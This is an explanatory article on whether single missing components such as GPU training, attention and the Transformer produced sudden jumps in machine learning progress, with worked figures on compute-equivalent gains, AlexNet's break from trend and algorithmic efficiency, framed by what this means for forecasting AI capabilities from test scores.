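# Missing components and sudden gains in machine learning: the historical cases and what they tell AI safety

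## What does it mean for one missing component to hold back an AI system?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from data how to do a task, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Progress has often looked uneven, with a type of system improving slowly for years and then quickly after someone added a new part. People tell this story about the graphics processors that researchers used to train image-recognition networks around 2012, the attention mechanism in language models, learning from human feedback, models that can take in very long texts, and "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.

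Whether the story is true matters for AI safety because much of the planning for dangerous AI relies on tests of current systems. Suppose a system has nearly everything it needs to carry out a serious cyberattack alone, but lacks one part. It will look like a weak attacker in tests until it gets that part. If new parts usually bring modest gains instead, the trend in test scores predicts the next year or two fairly well.

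### The parts of a language model

A component is any separable part of how people build, train or run an AI system. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The architecture determines which numbers are combined with which, and in what order. The calculation usually runs on graphics processors or similar chips that do many multiplications at once. Researchers call the total amount of calculation "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

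Training starts with pre-training, in which the network predicts each next token in a huge amount of text and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more likely. Everything after that is post-training. In learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes it toward the kind they prefer. In learning from checked answers, a program tests whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, and the model is rewarded when it passes. In a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner said this kind of checking was one reason why AI had advanced rapidly in mathematics and programming but not in areas such as event planning, where there is no clear signal of success. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that improvements increasingly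 come from post-training.

Run-time methods change how a finished model is used. They include the wording of the prompt, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is ordinary software that calls the model many times and passes results between the calls. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits what a finished model can do at run time. Toner points out that a code base fits into it easily, while the working knowledge of a university finance office (which forms are out of date, whom to phone for an exception) does not.

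### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

A missing component is one whose absence keeps a system performing well below what its other parts would allow. A bottleneck is the part that currently limits the system, so improving the other parts helps little. The two ideas overlap, but a bottleneck can also be a part that exists but works poorly. When a component is missing, there may be an overhang, which is ability that the other parts could already support and that appears quickly once the component is added.

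Historians of technology noticed this pattern long before AI researchers did. Thomas Hughes, who studied the spread of electric power, wrote in *Networks of Power* (1983) that as a technological system grows, "some components fall behind or out of line" and hamper the growth of the whole (quoted in the magazine strategy+business). Hughes called such a component a reverse salient, after a stretch of a military front that lags behind the rest of the line. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he gave the example of Edison's lamp filament. Early filaments did not last, and until Edison solved that problem, the entire lighting system, including generators and wiring, could not develop. Hughes found "bottleneck" too rigid a word, since a front is irregular and sometimes falls back. An inventor has to look at the whole system to see which part is behind. When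 engineers overcome one reverse salient, another forms, as the technology blog Rough Type observes.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, applied the term to AI in December 2025 in *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing. He gave the example of slide decks, which AI companies had long wanted their models to produce. The models did it by writing code that assembled the slides, and the results were rather dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw a whole slide as a single picture with readable text. Combined with a capable language model, it produced polished decks in any style. The intellectually demanding part is reading a source and deciding what belongs on each slide. By Mollick's account, AI had been able to do that for over a year, and this unused ability is an overhang.

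The example is fairly weak evidence. Mollick compared a handful of decks by eye and had no record of how slide quality had been changing before. Decks made the older way, by writing code, had also "improved a lot", so image generation was not the only way to get better slides. Image generators had also been improving for years, and in late 2025 that gradual improvement probably reached the point where a picture of a slide was good enough to use as a slide.

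### Average, product and minimum

How much one weak part matters depends on how the parts combine. In a system with six parts, each rated for quality from 0 to 1, five might score 0.9 and one 0.1. The simplest rule is to average the scores, so strong parts make up for weak ones.

A second rule multiplies the qualities together. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on it, and named the model after the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of other components. In the model each worker has a skill *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. With *n* tasks, output is proportional to

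$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

so one very bad task ruins the work of everybody else. Quantity cannot replace quality: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

Under the strictest rule, the minimum, the whole is exactly as good as its worst part. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) uses a structure of this kind to model work done in a sequence of interdependent steps, some by people and some by AI.

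| Rule | Five parts at 0.9, one at 0.1 | Weak part improved to 0.9 | Weak part still 0.1, the other five improved to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Repairing the weak part raises the average by about a sixth, but it multiplies both the product and the minimum by nine. The last column shows what happens when a research field works on the wrong parts. Perfecting the other five parts leaves the product at 0.10 and doesn't change the minimum.

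OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much a system's overall score can depend on the rule used to combine its ability scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) used scores that other researchers had published for GPT-5 on ten mental abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, storing new long-term memories, which is close to what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after release. Its average score was 58%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, was 16%, and its harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, was 0%. The 16% depends on how the zero is handled. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth. Replacing it with one percent would have given about 39%.

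Fourati also simulated a successor whose memory score rises from zero to 30% while nothing else changes. This raises the average by three points, to 61%, but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Fourati prefers the stricter rules, partly because a score that blends them (24% for GPT-5) is closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, since any sufficiently hard benchmark would produce a low number. The right rule surely depends on the task. A chatbot can write a good letter even if it is bad at arithmetic, but an agent that loses track of its goal halfway through a week-long project won't complete it.

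### When to expect a jump

A jump is progress on a measure far ahead of its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If scores had been rising two points a year and one new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year jump. The research group AI Impacts used this unit in its survey of past technologies.

Multiplying parts does not by itself produce jumps. If the weak part in the example improves from 0.1 to 0.9 by 0.1 a year, the product rises steadily, by about 0.06 a year. A jump requires the component to arrive quickly, or at least to cross some threshold of usefulness quickly. Such thresholds exist in practice. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows, in a model where tasks multiply together, that a firm's decision to automate can come suddenly, and cover several tasks at once, even while the machines improve smoothly.

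The other parts must also be good already. If the other five are at 0.5 instead of 0.9, raising the weak one from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.025 to the product instead of 0.47. The central property of Kremer's model is that improving one task is worth more when the others are done better. There must also be only one weak part, because if two are at 0.1, fixing one doesn't raise the minimum. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects something similar for the whole economy, with large gains from AI coming only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

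People can also do the work of a missing component, which makes the gain smaller when the component is finally added. One Useful Thing describes a project in which researchers used the model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve systematic medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take roughly twelve work-years. The AI could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases. An AI that can send the emails would suddenly make the process fully automated, which counts as a jump if one measures full automation. It would save little further labour, though, because nearly all the saving had already happened.

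This makes forecasting harder than extending a trend line. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that if AI abilities rose evenly, forecasters could extrapolate them fairly easily, but because abilities are uneven, forecasters who track the general level can be surprised by sharp gains in particular areas. It proposes publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile helps most if forecasters also know which weaknesses are holding back which tasks. The paper also argues that better coding ability speeds up AI research only to the extent that coding is what slows it down.

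### Measuring the size of a gain

Researchers compare very different components by converting each one's benefit into training compute. The measure is the compute-equivalent gain, and Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, lay it out step by step. Train a model with compute *C* and record its score. Add the component, keep the compute at *C*, and record the new, higher score. Then estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the component would need to reach that higher score. The gain is

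$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If a model with the new component reaches 70% on a test after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and a model without it would need 5 × 10²⁴, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain for Toolformer, a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about a thousandth as much compute as the original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was above 20. On another set of questions, the comparison showed only that the gain was above 7. The gain depends on the test because a tool helps only with some tasks, and a calculator, for example, does not improve a model's prose.

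A component's gain can be converted roughly into years of growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a fivefold gain is worth a little over one year of growth and a twentyfold gain about two, far short of a ten-year jump. Methods were also improving over the same period, so these components were worth even less time when measured against all progress.

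The gain can also change with the amount of compute, in which case the component is a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a fixed number. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes and found that some improvements helped at both, with a combined gain of up to 3.5. Others, which they had classed in advance as needing large scale, made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. So a component can look useless in small experiments and still be what the largest systems lack. The measure also fails when no amount of compute would have given the old system the ability, because *C′* then does not exist, even though this is the case where the component is most literally "missing".

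### Four tests for the historical cases

If only one component was missing, the other parts were ready beforehand, so the new component should work almost at once when someone adds it to an existing system. If it needed years of further growth in data or hardware, it was one of several missing parts, and whichever came last tends to get the credit. Davidson and colleagues note that many post-training and run-time methods start to work only once models are large enough. For such a method, there may be no good answer to whether the method or the model's size was the missing part.

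Researchers can test how much a component matters by removing it, retraining the system, and measuring how much performance drops. This is called an ablation. Combining the results of separate ablations can be misleading because the effects of components partly overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a set of improvements to language models, they got a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together delivered only a factor of 7.9. An ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance, because engineers tune a system around the parts it has. A fair comparison would retune the system after removing the component.

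One test of whether a system needed a particular component is whether something else could have done the same job. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (Understanding Society, 2020) recounts that many inventors of electric power technology, working independently, often solved the same problem at the same time. This is good evidence that the system needed a solution, but poor evidence that it needed any particular device. If several designs would have worked, the system was missing a function, and the component people now remember was one way to provide it.

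*Did the measure leave its earlier trend?* Answering this requires data from before the component arrived and a measure that does not itself create jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as a success only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of attempts; at 90% it succeeds on 35%, and at 99% on 90%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden gain on the whole task. Morris and colleagues cite a dispute in which some researchers reported abilities that appeared unpredictably as models grew, and others attributed the effect to the scoring. An indispensable component can also leave the trend unbroken if its first versions were weak and it improved at the same pace as everything else.

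## Was training on graphics processors what deep learning lacked?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. Most of its components are older than the chips that made it famous. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the network's error, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image and so need few parameters, date from 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation from 1989. By 2003 a convolutional network misread 0.40% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, the standard test. But an MNIST image has only 784 grey pixels and ten possible answers. Recognising a thousand kinds of object in colour photographs takes a far larger network,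 and training one on an ordinary processor took too long.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplication and addition. A layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$ computes each of its outputs as

$$y_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\right)$$

where *f* is a simple fixed function. No output depends on another output of the same layer, so thousands of small processors could compute them all at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) works through its instructions more or less in sequence and fetches its data over a single channel to memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers developed for video games and film animation, apply the same simple operation to many numbers in parallel.

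Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured the difference on a desktop graphics card with 240 cores. The main obstacle was moving data on and off the card. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that was arithmetic. They therefore kept all of the network's parameters permanently in the card's memory and brought in training examples in large batches. A network with about 0.6 million parameters then trained 13 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU. One with 45 million trained 73 times as fast, taking 29 minutes per million examples instead of almost 35 hours, because large matrices use more of the cores at once. The published networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and theirs went up to about 100 million. However, the experiments only timed how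 fast networks learned from unlabelled images, so they did not show that bigger networks recognised anything better.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) supplied some of that evidence in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained the plainest kind of network, with no convolution, by ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card that ran the training 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for 114 hours, which would have been about half a year on the CPU. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%). With enough training time, these deep plain networks learned well, although many researchers had thought they could not, since the signal that adjusts the parameters fades as it passes back through the layers.

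The network misclassified only four fewer digits than the previous record, an error rate of 0.39%, so the gain was too small to be a jump. Besides graphics processors, the network depended on a constant supply of slightly rotated and stretched copies of the training digits. Without them, its 12 million parameters would probably have memorised the 60,000 originals. The 2003 convolutional network had also used distorted copies, and had come within five digits of the same result.

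### AlexNet

GPU training made a large difference on ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million photographs that paid online workers had labelled with about 22,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could offer five labels for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Its top-1 error was the share for which the first label was wrong.

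Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The convolutional network had eight layers and 60 million parameters. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 graphics card, so they split it across two. Training took five to six days. The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed descriptions of image patches. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave an error of 16.4%. A single such network had an error of 18.2%, eight points lower than the runner-up's.

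### GPUs were one of several missing parts

Researchers had run neural networks on GPUs since about 2005, and if GPUs had been the only missing component, they should have worked almost as soon as they were tried. At first, researchers had to write the calculation as a series of graphics operations. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a language for programming its cards directly. ImageNet followed in 2009. Rectified linear units, which came into use around 2010, use a function *f* that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks that use them learn faster. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step so that the network cannot rely on memorised combinations, appeared in mid-2012.

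In 2012, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet could still lose to hand-designed features. The dropout paper, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), reports tests of convolutional networks on images from the 2010 ImageNet contest. Without dropout, the network had a top-1 error of 48.6%, slightly worse than the 45.7% of the best older method. With dropout, its error fell to 42.4%, and AlexNet later reached 37.5% on the same images.

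Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported what several parts of AlexNet contributed:

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Six times faster training, on a small network and an easier set of images |
| Second GPU, with twice as many pattern detectors in most convolutional layers | Top-1 error lower by 1.7 points, top-5 by 1.2 |
| Normalising the outputs of neighbouring detectors | Top-1 lower by 1.4 points, top-5 by 1.2 |
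| Random changes to the colours of training images | Top-1 lower by over 1 point |
| Overlapping regions when pooling nearby outputs | Top-1 lower by 0.4 points, top-5 by 0.3 |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | Top-1 lower by about 2 points |
| Dropout; shifted and mirrored training images | No figure, but "substantial overfitting" without either |

None of these effects comes close to the ten-point lead over the older methods, and adding them up would be risky because separate ablations overlap. The table also has no row for removing GPUs, which would have left the design unchanged but made training impractically slow. If each card did the work of 40 CPUs, as in Cireşan's experiments, one training run would have taken a single CPU more than a year. Giving up rectified linear units instead would have lengthened the run on the two cards to about a month, if the sixfold figure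 carries over to the bigger network. A month-long run is painful but possible, whereas people who need many runs to find a good design can't wait a year or more for each one.

The labelled images were about as necessary. Earlier labelled collections had mostly held tens of thousands of pictures, far too few to train AlexNet's 60 million parameters. But the images were not enough on their own, since every team in the contest had the same 1.2 million and the others' error rates stayed above 26%. Nor was adding a GPU to an older method enough. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), the Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects had used a GPU to train a support vector machine, which does not learn its own features. Its entry failed on 42.5% of images, while the AlexNet team's entry failed on 34.2% a year later.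 This looks like the multiplicative case, in which GPUs, labelled data and a convolutional network each helped little on this task without the other two. The network design had existed since 1989, so there was an overhang, but using it took at least two new components, and probably three, counting dropout.

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates et al., 2013) describes two ways to get more computing power: linking many ordinary machines or using GPUs. In 2012, Google linked machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores to train a system that learned to pick out cats, among other things. Hooker notes that a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. So deep learning had lacked a great deal of cheap parallel arithmetic, and GPUs were the cheapest way to get it.

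Waiting for faster computers would also have worked. Cireşan and colleagues say that computing power per euro grew 100-fold to 1,000-fold a decade, and at that rate a 40-fold speed-up would take five to eight years. They also say that CPU cores had become at least 20 times faster in a little over a decade, and at that pace the same speed-up could take up to about 15 years. GPUs therefore probably brought deep learning forward by roughly five to 15 years.

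### How far AlexNet broke the trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* checks whether the 2012 result was a jump. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. AlexNet reached 16.4% without extra training data, a further improvement of 9.4 points. That would have taken almost four years at the earlier rate, so the result came about three years early. But error may not fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with its reciprocal (one divided by the error), and found that the result came four and six years early, respectively. All three estimates are below the ten-year threshold for even a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

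The finding is fragile because the old trend consists of two contests, and so of a single year's improvement. A slightly better winner in 2010 would have changed it a lot:

| Error expressed as | Years early, with the real 2010 winner (28.2%) | Years early, if the 2010 winner had reached 27.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 3 | 7 |
| Logarithm | 4 | 9 |
| Reciprocal | 6 | 12 |

One more good team might easily have changed the result of one contest by 1.2 points, which would have pushed the reciprocal past the ten-year line. The older methods may also have stopped improving. The best of them scored 26.2% in 2012, no better than the winner of 2011, and if they had stalled, AlexNet's lead was worth more years than calculated. A longer record would help, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions a similar contest, Pascal VOC, that began in 2005. It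 used different images, so its scores do not simply extend the ImageNet series backwards.

The winning error then fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and 2.25% for 2017, after which the organisers retired the task. AlexNet cut the previous year's winning error by 36%, while the winners of 2014 and 2015 cut it by 43% and 47%. By that measure, 2012 was more the start of a faster trend than a single leap. Much of the speed came from other researchers switching to deep convolutional networks, which made up the vast majority of entries by 2013. More teams entered that year than in the previous three contests combined.

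### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues more broadly that research ideas face a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software that happen to exist, and a better idea may lose because it doesn't. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers already argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed massive parallelism, but most of the specialized machines companies built then were for logic programming, the dominant approach to AI, and few buyers wanted a chip for neural networks. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to produce. Demand for video games funded the GPU, which happened to suit neural networks too.

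The hardware lottery could now be holding back other ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs, because GPUs are optimised for matrix multiplication and capsule networks rely on other operations. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, arguing that chips tuned to today's dominant design could hinder alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run. So a poor result on current hardware is weak evidence against a proposed missing component.

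The argument is more convincing about the past than as a general rule. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the neural networks of the 1980s stand out partly because they eventually won. Ideas that failed on bad hardware and would also have failed on good hardware are not remembered in the same way. Hooker also overstates the case by writing that CPUs made it impossible to train networks with several layers. People had trained small convolutional networks on CPUs for years. Hardware also cannot explain why the breakthrough on photographs came in 2012 and not in 2008, when CUDA was already available but the labelled images and dropout were not.

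*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware design, because writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available creates a market for them. Once neural networks were profitable, companies did design chips for them, such as Google's tensor processing units. The accident that Hooker describes mattered most when nobody was willing to pay for chips suited to neural networks.

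### Efficiency gains after 2012

AlexNet's creators expected their results to improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Both arrived, but better designs also contributed a great deal. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy (79.1% top-5 in their version), and counted the operations it had used. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have cut the cost of the same computation by a factor of 11.

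The 44-fold gain came in steps. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, two versions of ShuffleNet needed 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet needed 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, batch normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network during training), residual connections that let signals skip layers, automated search for better designs, and choosing the right size of network. They did not isolate how much each idea contributed. The total gain is about the same size as the 40-fold to 73-fold speed-ups from moving to GPUs. But it took a field of researchers seven years, while anyone could get the GPU speed-ups by buying a graphics card and rewriting their code.

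The exact figure is uncertain. AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. The newer networks, unlike AlexNet, were trained with a smoother schedule for shrinking the size of each adjustment, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. Gundlach and colleagues found that in language models the measured rate of progress depends strongly on the system chosen as the baseline. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found a similar pace when they started from a stronger 2015 network, measuring a tenfold gain in four years, which is a halving every 17 months.

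Their count also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any gain AlexNet made over earlier methods. They think that gain was large, so 44-fold may greatly understate the progress of the period, but nobody has worked out how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet.

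## Was attention what language models lacked?

Until about 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network takes in a text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at every word. If $x_t$ is the word at step *t*, the new state is

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

In 2014 a typical neural translation system joined two such networks. The encoder processed the source sentence, and its final state served as a summary. The decoder then produced the translation from that summary alone. The summary contained the same number of values for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one.

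### Removing the fixed-length summary

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, guessed that the summary was a bottleneck. Their network kept the encoder's state at every word, not just the last one. Before producing each word of the translation, it calculated a weight for every source word and passed the weighted average of the states to the decoder, a method called attention. The network learned to calculate these weights as it learned to translate, so nobody had to mark which English word matched which French one.

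"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" compared networks with and without attention, each trained for about five days on the same 348 million words of English and French. The translations' BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, was 17.82 without attention and 26.75 with it. Scores fell steeply as sentences got longer for the network without attention, but did not fall at all for the network with it, even on sentences of 50 words or more. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat one without attention trained on sentences of up to 50.

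One test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital based on the doctor's status as a health care worker. The network without attention translated the first half correctly but ended with the French for "depending on his state of health".

Attention therefore improved an existing design as soon as someone added it, as a missing component should. But it did not cause a jump in machine translation as a whole. The best attention network scored 28.45 after longer training, while Moses, a conventional phrase-by-phrase system, scored 33.30 on the same test. The network's 30,000-word vocabulary could not handle rare words, and it beat Moses (36.15 to 35.63) only on sentences without them. Attention was also not the only way forward. Bahdanau and colleagues mention that another group had come close to the conventional systems with a fixed-length summary, using long short-term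 memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with gates that control what the state keeps and drops.

### A three-word example

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, put attention in the form that became standard:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each word has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that the network calculates from the word. The position that receives information has a query. The network multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to score how well they match. It divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

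Suppose a network translating "the black cat" into French has produced "le" and now needs "chat". Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the numbers in this example are invented. In each value, the first number stands for "animal" and the second for "dark colour".

| Word | Key | Score | Score divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| black | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
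| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |

The output is (0.67, 0.24), which is mostly "cat", even though "cat" is the third English word and "chat" is the second French word. Without the division, "cat" would have had a weight of 0.87. Real keys are much longer and produce larger scores, so skipping the division could put nearly all the weight on one word, which makes the weights hard to adjust in training.

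### What the Transformer changed

By 2017 attention was common, but nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and called the result the Transformer. In its layers, each word has its own query, key and value, and draws directly on the other words of the text. (When the model is producing text, each word can draw only on earlier ones.)

This matters most for training speed. A recurrent network cannot calculate $h_{1000}$ before $h_{999}$, so most of a graphics processor sits idle. A Transformer has no such dependency within a layer, so in training it processes all the words of a passage at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. It also links distant words in one step, whereas a recurrent network carries the information through every word in between. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and because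 attention by itself ignores word order, the designers had to add signals for it.

Vaswani and colleagues compared the Transformer with earlier systems on two translation tasks. They trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and the smaller one for twelve hours.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute in FLOP (German / French) |
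|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent with attention | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ / 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ / 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ / 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The gain in quality was modest, at two points in German and half a point in French, where the smaller Transformer scored below the older systems. The reduction in compute was much larger. The smaller model beat the best earlier German result with a twenty-third of the compute, and the larger one beat the best earlier French result with about a fiftieth. The Transformer was not the only model in 2017 that could train in parallel, since ConvS2S had also dropped recurrence.

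### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much all improvements in methods had contributed in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for about 230 language models and fitted a formula relating loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) to a model's size, training data and year. The compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period.

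The 22,000-fold figure in "Algorithmic progress in language models" comes from compounding an average rate over nine years, and no pair of models in the paper's data shows a difference that large. The paper estimates the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 46, which is worth nearly two years of progress in methods. It also tests whether progress sped up after any particular year, and finds a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year of the Transformer. Data from before then are sparse, so this is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

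People also cite a larger figure of 61, which Hernandez and Brown got by comparing the Transformer with a translation network from 2014. That network had no attention, so the figure includes the effects of both adding attention and removing recurrence.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements made up the 22,000. They started with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters:

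| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal signals for word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the simple function inside layers | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

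All of these are small, and because their effects overlap, four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 together gave a factor of only 1.33. Including the switch from an LSTM raised the total at this scale to 7.9. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data and other improvements brought it to about 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters, on the same web text. In both families the loss approached a floor of about 1.9, which reflects how unpredictable text is in itself. The part above the floor shrank as a power of the training compute *C*:

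$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so Transformers improved faster as compute grew. A Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so almost all of the difference came with the original design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

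The exponents determine how fast the gap widens. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM's compute must rise as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between them therefore grows as

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

and every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

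Extending these lines, Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between bigger models and more text, gives a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted gives a factor of 2.6. That includes a factor of 2, taken from other research, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360. Measured on a log scale because the gains multiply, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total (log 352 / log 3,360).

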